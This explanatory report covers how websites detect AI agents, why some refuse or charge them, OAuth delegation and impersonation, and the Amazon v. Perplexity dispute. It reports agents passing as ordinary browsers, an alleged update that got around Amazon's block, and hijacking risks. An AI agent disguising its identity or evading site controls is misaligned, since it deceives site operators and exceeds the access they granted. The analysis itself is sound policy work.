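# Access rules that treat AI agents differently from humans, and the incentive to misreport

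## How websites identify their visitors, and where AI agents fit

Websites, companies and online communities increasingly apply different access rules to AI agents than to people. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes steps toward a goal, such as browsing, buying or writing code, with little step-by-step direction. Some sites refuse agents, some charge them, and some reserve certain actions for humans. Enforcing these rules requires knowing which visitors are agents. But the operator (the company or person that runs the agent) and the user (the person it acts for) often have a reason to hide this, because the agent may lose access if it identifies itself as AI. Whether it can pass for an ordinary browser depends on a few technical signals.

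Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, reports in *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) that more than half of the traffic reaching those sites now comes from automated clients, and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part. Akamai, which sells similar services, reported that AI-driven traffic grew 200 percent in 2025. Both companies sell tools for managing bots, so they have a commercial interest in these figures. "Automated" traffic also includes search-engine crawlers and price scrapers, as well as anything built on a language model.

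### What one request gives away

When a person opens an online shop in a browser, the browser connects to the shop's server, agrees on a method of encryption, and requests the page. The request consists mostly of short lines of text called headers. The server returns the page, the browser asks for its images and scripts, and the person begins to scroll, type and click. *HTTP Semantics*, by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, defines HTTP as a stateless protocol, meaning that each request has to make sense by itself. The server never observes the person, so the site's owner has to infer who is there from a name, an address, and the client's technical traits and behavior over time.

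Software that requests a web page identifies itself in a line of text called the User-Agent string, which is sent as a header. Browsers generally send one with every request, according to WICG's *User-Agent Client Hints*, a draft specification for an alternative. http.dev's *User-Agent* gives the format as a product name, a slash and a version number, with optional comments in parentheses. A string can hold several of these in a row. Browser strings have grown long for historical compatibility, and so have those of crawlers (programs that move through the web by following links). For example, the sample string that Amazon publishes for its crawler Amazonbot also contains the names Mozilla, AppleWebKit, Chrome and Safari. The protocol doesn't check that the string matches the program sending it, so a developer can set it to anything, including the exact string of a popular browser. According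 to API Evangelist, a site that catalogs programming interfaces, this was tolerable when a false string only skewed a website's visitor statistics. It is less tolerable now that websites use the string to decide whether an AI agent may read a page.

A network address is harder to invent, because the server has to send its reply there. The address shows which network a request came from, such as a home broadband provider or a data center. Operators can also publish the addresses their crawlers use, as Amazon does for Amazonbot. If a request bears Amazonbot's name but comes from an unlisted address, somebody else probably sent it. This check only catches borrowed names, so it misses an operator that drops its own name and uses unpublished addresses. Ordinary people can also appear under another address by using a relay service such as a VPN.

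A site can also examine a client's fingerprint, the set of technical traits it reveals incidentally. When a client opens an encrypted connection, its first message lists the encryption methods it supports, in order of preference, and different software produces different lists. Software also differs in which headers it sends and in what order. Once the page has loaded, a script on it can query the browser for screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. The site can then check these traits for contradictions. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, recorded six agent systems on their own website, running each 30 times on the same instructions. One system gave conflicting accounts of its browser in two different headers in 93 percent of its requests, and another sent combinations of headers that no real browser produces in 89 percent. But developers can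 fix such errors once they know of them, and a third system already sent headers close to those of a human visitor's browser.

Agents that run in an unmodified browser leave fewer contradictions to find. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven browsing agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a test website, collecting 1,000 runs per agent and 546 from the students. They then trained a classifier to tell the visitors apart. Using browser fingerprints alone, it reached an F1 score of 0.82 (the measure runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and mistaken identifications). OpenAI's Atlas browser, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and the open-source Browser Use produced the same fingerprint on a Mac because the script was measuring the Mac. The students worked on their own computers, so none of them happened to share a fingerprint with an agent, but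 Wang and colleagues warn against expecting this in practice.

Behavior separated the groups far better. The students' pointers traveled across the page, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to the spot they were about to click. Several agents pasted text or filled a field in one step, and those that typed left average gaps of less than ten milliseconds between keys. Using such features raised the F1 score above 0.999. When Wang and colleagues tested the classifier on a task absent from its training data, the score from behavior alone fell as low as 0.63, although adding the fingerprints brought it back above 0.93. The combined classifier also needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance, and the one that used only behavior needed about three. Kang and colleagues, who report perfect accuracy on complete visits, got an F1 score only a little above 60 percent after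 the first three requests. In both studies, every visitor belonged to a kind that the classifier had been trained on. A live website may get visitors of other kinds, and developers can change how their agents type and scroll in the next release.

### What sites do with the signals

A site can use robots.txt, a text file at its root, to list by User-Agent name which pages each crawler should leave alone. The IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards, says in its standard for the file that crawlers "are requested to honor" these rules, but that the rules "are not a form of access authorization." A crawler that ignores the file still gets the page unless some other mechanism stops it. A site also can't list a crawler individually unless the crawler has a name. Amazon's documentation gives three, Amazonbot, Amzn-SearchBot and Amzn-User, which sites can allow or disallow separately,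 and warns that a change may take about 24 hours to take effect. The system depends on operators cooperating, and Kang and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found widespread violations by AI crawlers.

Login credentials control access. The site checks a password and gives the browser a token, which the browser sends back with each later request. The token is good evidence of which account is in use but very poor evidence of who is using it, because an agent working in a logged-in browser sends the same token as its user would.

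Many sites rely on a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai, whose servers receive requests before the site does, to sort their visitors. The company weighs the signals described above, along with what it has seen of the same client on other sites. It then lets the request through, refuses it, or sets a test such as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Cloudflare also keeps a register of "verified bots," which, as Lee explains in *The age of agents*, admits bots that are open about who they are and what they do. Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) describes controls specifically for personal agents, which the company added in November 2026. Filtering on this scale blocks some visitors it should admit and admits some it should block. Parvez (2026), in *Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web*, notes that some sites block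 agents on purpose, while in other cases agents run into security measures or are mistaken for scrapers, so a refusal does not always reflect a decision about AI.

### Four kinds of automated visitor

Training crawlers are the easiest to recognize. They collect text for training AI models, and no user is waiting for the result. Examples include OpenAI's GPTBot and Amazon's Amazonbot, which collects data that Amazon says it may use for training. (Search crawlers such as Anthropic's Claude-SearchBot work in much the same way but build an index.) A cooperative operator gives its crawler a distinctive name and publishes its address range, which is all a site needs to identify it. An operator can easily remove the name, but the crawler still has to fetch a great many pages, and that volume is conspicuous unless the operator slows the crawler down or spreads its requests over many addresses.

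An on-demand fetcher opens a page because a user has just asked a question. Akamai gives a typical case: a user asks a chatbot for the main events of the last 24 hours, the model chooses which news sites to consult, software retrieves their pages in real time, and the user reads a summary without visiting any of the sites. OpenAI's fetcher is named ChatGPT-User, and Perplexity's is named Perplexity-User. Sites identify these fetchers almost entirely by their names and published addresses, because a visit may last for a single page and leave little behavior to analyze. If the operator replaces the fetcher's name with a browser's, the site must rely on the address and the fingerprint.

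An agent inside the user's own browser is harder to identify, even if it falsifies nothing. Claude for Chrome is a browser extension; Atlas and Perplexity's Comet are whole browsers with an agent built in. Their requests come from the user's home connection under a generic browser name, with the fingerprint of the user's own machine. The browser may also be logged in to the user's accounts. These signals accurately describe a browser on a person's computer, and only behavior reveals that software is operating it. Wang and colleagues tested such agents with the AI-bot controls in Cloudflare's free plan switched on. Cloudflare stopped some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's own servers during the sessions, but the agents on the local machine still finished their tasks.

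An agent in a cloud browser runs on a computer in a data center and may be working while its user is asleep. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, both launched in September 2026, are the prominent examples. Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a larger one) that holds both the agent and the user's data, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* (2026). Each Dot also has its own cloud computer, as Riley reported in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI advertises Dots for jobs such as scheduling meetings and arranging travel, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

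With these agents, the address and the fingerprint become informative again, but they point to a data center and a standardized machine and reveal nothing about the user. Manus, a cloud agent in the study by Wang and colleagues, reported the same type of Linux system in about 97 percent of its runs. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, summarizes Cloudflare's complaint that a site often sees only the agent and must decide whether to trust it without direct information about the person behind it. VPNs and older cloud browsers raised the same problem, but a site could block them and ask people to switch the service off. Cloudflare argues that this stops working when most traffic comes from agents, which it expects to happen soon, though it gives no date.

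A cloud agent's operator chooses what name it sends to websites. *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks* (Manic, 2026) reports that Meta's agent Muse browses the web as the user's own activity, according to Meta's engineering post. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) reports that Amazon wanted to keep Muse out but had no user agent to name in robots.txt, so it relied on its Conditions of Use. By November, Muse accounted for most of the AI agent requests that one security firm observed, according to *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* (Southern, 2026). The firm could evidently recognize Muse, so an agent can be detectable even if websites cannot name it in robots.txt. However, the firm's count excludes any agents it could not detect.

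### The cheapest signal

The User-Agent string is the easiest signal to read and to falsify. It arrives with the first request, any site can act on it with a one-line rule, and a developer can change it just as easily. To check IP addresses, a site needs a list that somebody maintains, and a visitor needs access to other addresses to evade the check. Fingerprinting and behavioral analysis require scripts on the page and a stock of known examples. Behavioral analysis also takes a minute or so, during which the visitor is already on the site. Few small sites will build these systems themselves. Signed requests, in which an operator proves its agent's name cryptographically, make agents hard to impersonate, but an operator that doesn't want to name its agent can omit the signature.

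A site that relies on declared names therefore applies its rule mainly to the agents that declare themselves. The results of Wang and colleagues' trial of Cloudflare's free controls largely fit this pattern. Six of the seven agents completed every task, and only Manus could not get through. Manus is listed under its own name in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Wang and colleagues concluded that it probably failed because it identified itself. The trial did not cover Cloudflare's paid products and took place before the company introduced its November controls.

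## Rules that depend on whether the actor is human or AI

A status-based rule is an access rule whose outcome depends on whether the actor is a human or an AI. Sites with such rules are the main ones that need to know whether a visitor is an agent. A rule is status-based if, under it, a site would serve a person but refuse or charge an agent that took the same steps at the same speed from the same account. A conduct-based rule, such as a limit of 60 page requests a minute, would treat both the same, even if agents exceed the limit far more often than people do. A ban on all automated tools is status-based under this test, although it also blocks simple scripts that contain no AI.

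### Forms of the rule

The simplest rule is to exclude bots, and news publishers have been adopting it. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) describes the Journal's move in November 2026 to disallow bots by default as part of a wider response to bot traffic, which now rivals traffic from human readers.

Other sites let an AI agent in only if it meets a condition that people don't have to meet. Reuters and Time block AI bots by default and admit only those on an approved list, as Southern reported in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (2026). Yelp told TechCrunch that it allows only AI agents that pay for its data licensing program, according to an October article in The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026).

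A lighter rule requires agents only to declare themselves. In *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose request headers in which an agent would state who it is, whom it represents and what it intends to do. A person's browser would not have to state any of this. A site with this rule can still serve everyone, but once agents declare themselves, the site needs only a small change to start refusing or charging them.

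Some rules admit agents but reserve certain actions for humans. Coach and Gap let agents browse but not check out, according to a CNBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026). eBay's user agreement prohibits "buy-for-me agents" and "LLM-driven bots" that place orders without human review (Apetrei, 2026, *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse*). The German bank Scalable Capital opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August. The assistants can analyze a portfolio and place trades, but the user has to approve the trades, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*).

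A few places let only AIs participate. Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, let AI agents post and invited people to watch. This reverses the usual incentive to pose as human, because a person who wants to post there gains by posing as an agent.

Many of these rules also distinguish between agents. JPMorgan Chase bars "outside" agents, and Yelp admits paying ones. Amazon is in disputes with Perplexity and Meta over their shopping agents, while its own Buy for Me feature buys goods from other brands' websites. A site with these rules may stop an agent for being an AI, but whether the agent ultimately gets access depends on who operates it and what that operator has agreed to.

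### Written rules and accidental refusals

Sites sometimes block agents without anyone there having decided to. CNBC cites an August audit by Billions Network, an agent security company, which found that retailers such as Target sometimes "block shopping agents by accident." Walmart is a partner of Meta and wants Muse's customers, yet Muse ran into checks on Walmart's site. Walmart said it had not built them to stop the agent, according to InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the Engadget article by Parvez. In such cases, anti-bot software applies a status-based rule that contradicts the company's own policy.

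From outside, a deliberate block on agents and a bot filter that happens to catch them can look identical. Users told The Verge that Cars.com and Amtrak had stopped working with their agents, and The Verge suggested that companies might be blocking agents quietly. An update to a bot filter would produce the same complaints. eBay is a more confusing case. For some weeks, one reader had relied on Muse for a daily roundup of the watches listed there, including their prices and condition, until the agent reported that eBay had blocked it. eBay's written rule concerns orders without human review, but the agent was only reading listings. When The Verge tried other searches, Muse sometimes sent users to outside sites that mirrored eBay's listings, and as of November 12 its access to eBay was inconsistent. eBay's spokesperson called the company's approach to third parties selective and declined to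 say whether it had recently added new limits.

*If you block an AI agent, you are teaching it to recommend* (Ginzburg, 2026) describes a scan in which agents visited more than 1,500 organizations in 25 industries, identified themselves, read only public pages and never signed in. As of late October, 26 percent of the sites blocked them. Ginzburg runs Encore AI, a company that builds agents, and has an interest in the result. The figure also combines sites that chose to refuse agents with sites whose filters blocked them automatically, so it measures how often a declared agent is blocked and can't show how many companies have adopted a rule.

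### The refusals of autumn 2026

Within weeks of the launch of Muse and Dots in September, users reported that well-known sites were refusing access to both, as well as to agents from xAI and the startup Instinct. The companies gave quite different reasons.

Banks cited security. On JPMorgan's earnings call in mid-October, its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let "just any outside agent" in because this was too risky for clients and for JPMorgan. The chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, said some agents move money by using shared credentials and reading information off the screen, which he called unsafe. He warned that customers who hand over their credentials may be liable for what the agent does. Charles Schwab confirmed that it blocks agents from accounts for security reasons. In late November, American Express told customers that an agent that signs in with their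 credentials "may no longer be able to connect."

JPMorgan's rule is hard to classify. A spokesperson told Hong that the bank stops third-party agents that obtain customers' banking credentials but supports customer-authorized data sharing through open banking providers. Muse can read balances and transactions this way, through the financial technology company Plaid. If the bank would also refuse a human assistant who logged in with the customer's password, this part of its rule is about sharing passwords rather than about AI. Dimon's wording is broader and sounds like a rule about AI agents in general.

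Banks may also have a commercial motive for blocking AI agents. Huxiu's *银行封杀AI Agent，不是怕被盗，是怕1.6万亿存款被AI搬家* (2026), a Chinese commentary, cites the Financial Times as reporting that Citi and Bank of America worry about agents moving customers' money to accounts that pay more. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 1.5 percent a year on all of it would cost them about $24 billion annually. That is an extreme case, since many customers would presumably leave their money where it is even if they had an agent. The security risk is still real, and a bank can be motivated by both. We could learn how much each matters by seeing whether the banks eventually let agents move savings through a channel they consider safe. The channel that JPMorgan's spokesperson described is for sharing data.

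Delta's position is less clear. The Verge reported that the airline was preventing agents from booking tickets for users. But according to InternetUA, Delta told TechCrunch only that it has no integration for booking through third-party agents, and did not confirm that it was deliberately blocking any particular agent. The lack of an integration doesn't explain why an agent can't use the ordinary website. Huxiu suggests that airlines fear losing the chance to sell upgrades, baggage and seat selection during a booking, but Delta has not given that reason. CNBC also lists United Airlines among the companies that block or limit agents.

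Yelp's reason is the plainest, because its rule includes a price. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, calls it "a price list, not a principle." Companies in the same business have made opposite choices. According to Huxiu, Booking refuses agents while Expedia cooperates with them. Meta has partnerships with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, and Shopify has opened its network of storefronts to agents. Gap is also on CNBC's list of retailers that keep agents from checking out, so its policy apparently depends on whose agent it is. These differences suggest that refusing agents, at least in travel and retail, is a business judgment on which reasonable competitors disagree.

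### Reasons to treat agents differently, and replies

Bandara and colleagues say the web has assumed that a human visitor is one individual, moves at human speed, reads for personal use, and is socially and legally accountable. The case for status-based rules is largely that agents break these assumptions. Bandara and colleagues accept much of that diagnosis but reject blanket blocking. Under their agent-as-human-proxy principle, an agent acting for a person inherits that person's claim to access and the matching obligations, so it should get the same access its user would.

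**Agents lack human limits.** Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) is a position paper on agents that run remotely, such as Muse and Dots. As Rijo quotes it, the paper points out that agents work around the clock without tiring, act in parallel and tolerate friction that no person would. Sites have relied on human limits when deciding how much capacity to buy and how to make money. In an earlier post, Cloudflare warned that sites designed for people would have to cope with "faster, and potentially greedier, agents."

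A site can instead limit speed and volume directly. An agent looking up one fare puts about as much load on an airline's site as a person doing the same, and a person with a script can do far more damage than either. Bandara and colleagues therefore recommend rate limits rather than blanket blocking. Under the proxy principle, ten agents working for one user would presumably have to share that user's allowance, which would resolve the worry about agents acting in parallel.

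Rate limits are harder to apply when many users share one agent platform, because their requests may reach the site from the same source. Cloudflare notes that the standard response to an attack is to block all further requests from its source, which could also stop the platform's honest users "who just want to order pizza." A per-user limit would avoid this, but only if the site can tell the platform's users apart.

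AI agents' patience is harder to regulate than their speed. Suppose a shop offers a refund to anyone who completes a long form, and expects most customers to give up. If a million customers each send an agent to file one valid claim, nobody exceeds any limit, but the shop can't afford the refunds. A conduct-based remedy would be to withdraw the offer for everyone, but then the people who used to fill in the form themselves would lose it too. Whether this justifies a status-based rule depends on whether the shop was entitled to count on customers giving up. A bank doesn't seem entitled to count on customers leaving their deposits idle, because the customers own the money and would be better off if it earned interest. A free service that can exist only because few people use it heavily has a better claim to rely on light use.

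**Agents break business models that depend on human attention.** An agent skips advertisements, ignores recommended products and declines upgrades. In *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web’s Rules of Engagement*, Srinivasan (2026) complains that forecasts of agent shopping overlook the effects on businesses built on the current web. Publishers have the strongest evidence of harm. Bandara and colleagues cite Cloudflare's finding that in mid-2025 Anthropic's crawler fetched 73,000 pages for every human visitor it sent back. But that crawler was collecting pages for its operator. As Lee observes, individual users now direct bots too, and an agent that buys a shirt for its user brings the shop a sale.

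Defenders of agents also reply that visitors never owed a site their attention. People often ignore advertisements, and they used price comparison tools long before AI agents existed. EFF, the American digital-rights group, counts automated comparison shopping among the benefits of an open internet, along with journalism, security research and investigations of discrimination that rely on automated access. Neely relays Meta's commercial argument that a business that rejects a personal agent is also rejecting the customer who uses it.

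Ginzburg goes further and argues that businesses that refuse agents will lose sales without knowing it. An agent that can't complete a booking on one site finishes the task on another, and its user may never learn that the first site was an option. An agent with a memory may avoid the first site next time, and developers may train later models on sites where tasks succeed. The immediate effect is easy to believe, but the longer-term ones are predictions from someone who sells agents. The present stakes for shops are also small. Agents account for 0.4 percent of global e-commerce transactions and 0.2 percent of their value, according to Bain & Co. research cited by CNBC. That could change quickly. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that about a quarter of Muse's 10 million users were shopping through an agent, spending an average of $200 per order.

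The proxy principle can support charging agents for pages that people read for free, provided the charge replaces something that people contribute. If an agent owes what its user would have owed, and the user would have seen the advertisements around an article, then an agent that reads the article without giving anything in return has taken more than its user could. Bandara and colleagues accept that some access must cost money, and they propose subscriptions that meter content in tokens (the small units of text that language models process), with a rate-limited free tier. The principle gives much less support to a shop that refuses a paying customer's agent because the agent won't look at the other products.

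**Agents are harder to hold accountable than people.** A shop can ban a dishonest customer, and a bank can call the police. When a cloud agent makes a mistake, the site may not know whose agent it was, and the user, the operator and the site can each blame one of the others. Mistakes are common enough to matter. In a Visa study that CNBC describes, 22 models from 12 AI labs carried out shopping tasks, such as buying a television or a laptop. They failed about 43 percent of runs. In more than half of those failures, or more than one run in five overall, the agent bought something that didn't meet the customer's requirements.

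Hong also cites a Cloud Security Alliance research note about a criminal campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly worked together to breach at least 27 organizations and took more than 600,000 credit card records from two of them. The campaign is a good reason for companies to improve their security, but it has little bearing on whether to admit a customer's shopping agent, because the criminals wouldn't have followed an access policy.

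Cloudflare addresses the accountability problem with what it calls the Intermediation Principle. Users and sites should keep their business relationship, and everyone should keep their security responsibilities, whether or not an agent stands between them. A site should be able to "recognize, serve, and hold accountable" a user who arrives through an agent just as it could a user who comes directly. On this view, the site lacks information about the user, and the remedy is to supply it. Losses from mistaken purchases are a separate problem that contracts can settle. Some retailers have already added terms that disclaim liability when a user's agent buys the wrong thing, which shifts the cost away from the retailer without refusing the agent.

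This reply depends on information that mostly isn't available yet. In Ginzburg's scan, only 1 percent of organizations let customers approve an agent for a limited task and withdraw the approval later. Until that changes, a bank that must either admit an agent with the customer's full password or refuse it has a reasonable case for refusing.

The two principles are similar but not identical. Bandara and colleagues want agents to have the same presumption of access as the people they represent. Cloudflare's Intermediation Principle preserves the existing relationship between user and site, including the site's freedom to decide whom it serves. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking agents, so it has a commercial interest in that freedom. It also wants the agent and its operator to be recognizable and accountable, "because an Agent can do what no User could." Human visitors don't have this duty,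 so the principle includes a status-based rule. Bandara and colleagues also endorse such a rule when they ask agents to send identifying headers. Both proposals oppose treating an agent as though it had no customer behind it, but neither requires sites to ignore the difference between agents and people.

The proxy principle also assumes that someone else can exercise a person's claim to access, which isn't always true. A student admitted to an exam can't send a friend to sit it, however honest the friend is. Similarly, if a site's rules already prevent customers from lending their accounts to other people, a customer has no access to pass on to an agent.

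**Some activities are worthwhile only when the participants are human.** Unlike the other reasons, this one would still apply if agents were slow, paid for what they used and were fully accountable. A member of a bereavement group wants to hear from people who have lost someone. A volunteer software project may set aside easy tasks so that newcomers can learn by doing them, and if an agent completes one, even perfectly, a newcomer loses the chance to learn from it. Petitions and dating sites also depend on people taking part, and no limit on agents' conduct can substitute for that.

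According to this argument, a person may not send an agent to make a friend for them, because they would not have made the friend themselves. The proxy principle is therefore a weak objection to it. A stronger objection is that the argument applies to very few of the sites that now refuse agents. Delta's passengers, for example, don't choose the airline to be among people who booked their own tickets. Even where the argument applies, a strict rule can exclude people it should protect, such as a support group member who relies on AI to write in a second language. Enforcing the rule also burdens the humans it serves. Neely warns that attempts to keep agents out could mean more screens asking everyone to prove they are not robots.

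Access rules can also treat reading and contributing differently. Bandara and colleagues would let agents read the web, but they want published content to carry a verifiable record of how much human supervision went into it. They fear a loop in which AI systems produce text from other AI systems' text and drift away from anything a person has checked. A forum could follow the same reasoning and let agents read every thread but allow only humans to post.

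### Hard cases for the definition

Under the definition, each actor is either a human or an AI, but people use a lot of software that falls in between. In those cases, it helps to ask who chose the action the rule governs.

A screen reader processes a whole page and turns it into speech or braille for a blind user, but the user chooses which links to follow and which buttons to press. The actor is therefore a human, and a rule against AI agents doesn't apply. Anti-bot software might still mistake the user for an agent, because a person who navigates by keyboard produces none of the pointer movements that helped Wang and colleagues tell students from agents. A policy could therefore exclude some disabled users without ever mentioning them.

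A password manager holds the user's banking credentials, which is part of JPMorgan's objection to agents, and it fills in a login form in one step, as several agents do. But it does nothing after the login, and the user decides what happens in the account. A bank that banned all software from entering passwords would ban password managers along with agents, and probably make its customers less safe. If the danger comes from software deciding what to do inside the account, the rule should restrict that specifically.

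Someone who asks a chatbot for a product review and pastes it into a shop's website is a human actor for the purposes of access, because that person opened the page and chose to post. A status-based access rule doesn't cover this case, though a separate rule about AI-written content might. The distinction becomes less clear if the same person pastes in hundreds of reviews without reading them, because the AI then determines everything except when they are posted. For a forum that wants posts from humans, this is as bad as admitting an agent, and a rule about who may log in won't prevent it.

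The most difficult case is an agent whose user approves every step. It can still meet the definition used here, which is that an AI agent works with little step-by-step direction, because approving a step is weaker than directing it. If the agent searches 40 listings and presents one, the user can accept or reject it without learning what the other 39 were. Companies also disagree about whether approval is enough to make an agent acceptable. eBay's written ban doesn't cover an agent that submits each order for review, and Scalable Capital builds the same review requirement into its platform. JPMorgan's stated objection to agents that obtain credentials contains no exception for supervised ones. eBay's rule is also difficult to apply, because the order that reaches its servers may look the same whether the user studied it, approved it without looking, or never saw it.

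## Who is acting when an agent uses a person's account

An agent usually places an order under the customer's name, so the shop's records may look as if the customer had placed it alone. The customer, the agent and the agent's operator all had some part in the order. Which of them counts as the actor determines whose permissions apply and who is responsible for a mistake. It also affects whether the agent deceives the shop by appearing as the customer.

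### Delegation and impersonation

Designers of login systems dealt with a version of this problem before AI agents existed. OAuth is a widely used set of standards that lets a person give a program limited access to an account held elsewhere. The program presents a token, a piece of data that shows the service whose rights the program is using. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, sets out how a program can trade one token for another and distinguishes two ways of acting for someone else.

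In impersonation, A receives B's rights within a defined context and "is indistinguishable from B in that context," so the service receiving the token treats A as B. In delegation, A keeps a separate identity and is identified to the service as B's representative. Impersonation in this technical sense doesn't imply fraud, since B may have agreed to it and the token's issuer may know about it. It can also be limited, for example by a token that works only once or expires quickly.

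The tokens differ in one field, called "act" (for actor). Suppose Ana asks a shopping agent to look up her past orders at a shop. Depending on which kind of token the agent presents, the shop's log could contain the following.

| What the log records | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder ("sub") | ana@example.com | ana@example.com |
| Actor ("act") | no entry | shopping-agent.example |
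| Permission ("scope") | read orders | read orders |
| Event | order history opened | order history opened |

The first log shows Ana opening her order history, while the second shows the agent opening it for her. If Ana later complains that somebody has been in her account, the first log gives the shop no reason to suspect the agent. With the second, the shop can find everything the agent did, suspend the agent without closing Ana's account, and check whether other customers had the same problem.

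An operator can't set up delegation alone. To request a delegation token, a program submits one token for the user and another for itself, and the authorization server, which issues tokens, determines whether the new one names both. If a shop offers only a password login, an operator that wants to declare its agent has no "act" field to do it in.

The field also identifies the actor without specifying what kind of actor it is. In one of the standard's examples, the actor is admin@example.net, which could be a human administrator. A shop with a status-based rule would still have to find out that shopping-agent.example is software. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft proposal from April, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing standards have no consistent way to represent delegated relationships across the common kinds of token, or to classify the types of actor involved.

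The standard lets a token name more than one agent by nesting one "act" field inside another. If Ana's agent hands the job to a second agent, the token can name the second agent in the outer field, as the current actor, and Ana's agent in the inner one. Jones and colleagues require the receiving service to base its access decision on the current actor and the token's main fields, and to treat earlier actors as information only. A shop that follows the standard therefore can't refuse the second agent just because it has banned the first.

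Many agents bypass these mechanisms by working in a browser where the user is already logged in. In the standard's terms, this is an unusually broad form of impersonation, because the agent can generally do whatever the user could do in that session. Amazon and Perplexity have been in a dispute over an agent of this kind since 2025.

### How Perplexity's assistant shops

Perplexity, an AI company best known for its search engine, first bought goods on Amazon through its own accounts. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written for Amazon, the company's outside lawyer Kaba (2025) writes that a Perplexity feature called "Buy with Pro" placed customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Kaba writes that this broke the terms of Amazon Prime and could make returns difficult, and that Perplexity agreed in November 2024 to stop. Amazon could see Perplexity's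 accounts but not the customers behind them. With Perplexity's next product, Amazon could see the customers' accounts but not Perplexity's involvement.

Comet, released in 2025, is a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. Judge Milan Smith describes how it works in the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The browser runs on the user's own computer, much as Google Chrome does. When the user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The browser on the user's computer then requests Amazon's pages through the user's account.

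The dispute centered on Perplexity not declaring its agent to Amazon. Smith writes that Perplexity chose not to use a User-Agent string that would have shown Amazon when a user had activated the agent, and Kaba alleges that Comet identified itself as Google Chrome. If the string had included a distinctive name, Amazon could have blocked the Assistant while still letting the same customer shop by hand.

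Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the Amazon store. It complained again in August 2025, after detecting the Assistant there. Amazon alleges in its lawsuit that it put up a technical barrier on August 19 and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the Assistant's User-Agent string in response to the block, and the appeals court did not decide whether it had.

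Amazon asked Perplexity to be transparent about its agent's identity and also to respect Amazon's right to limit what the agent does in customer accounts, according to the complaint as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025).

Perplexity replied that Amazon was using legal threats to "block innovation and make life worse for people," according to Insurance Journal (2025). Perplexity argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. This is close to the proxy principle of Bandara and colleagues. Digital Watch also reports that critics fear Amazon, which has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, could use disclosure rules to keep out competitors.

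Kaba also gives reasons that don't depend on that rivalry. The Assistant might fail to choose the best price or delivery method, and it didn't let customers add products to an existing delivery, an option that can mean faster delivery and fewer shipments. Kaba also cites reports that attackers could hijack Comet, in one case by getting the user to click a single link. This risk is a problem for Perplexity's argument about inherited permissions. A hijacked agent is no longer doing what its user asked, but it still has the user's permissions, and its actions still appear in the shop's log as the user's.

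### The injunction and the Ninth Circuit's reversal

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California statute. Congress wrote the CFAA mainly to punish hacking as a crime, but the law also lets victims sue. For the claim at issue, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer, did so without authorization or beyond what it was authorized to do, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

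On March 9, 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reports that the order required Perplexity to stop using Comet to buy from Amazon on shoppers' behalf. Chesney had indicated at the hearing that it was a close call, but she found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon." On that view, a customer can't let an agent into an account if the company that runs the site has refused the agent access.

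The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused it the following week, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. On August 4, a three-judge panel vacated it.

Smith bases the opinion on the word "access" and does not decide the question of authorization. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and Smith reads "whoever" as a person. The word covers companies as well as individuals, but the Assistant is neither. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool," Smith writes, so it cannot be the one who accesses Amazon.

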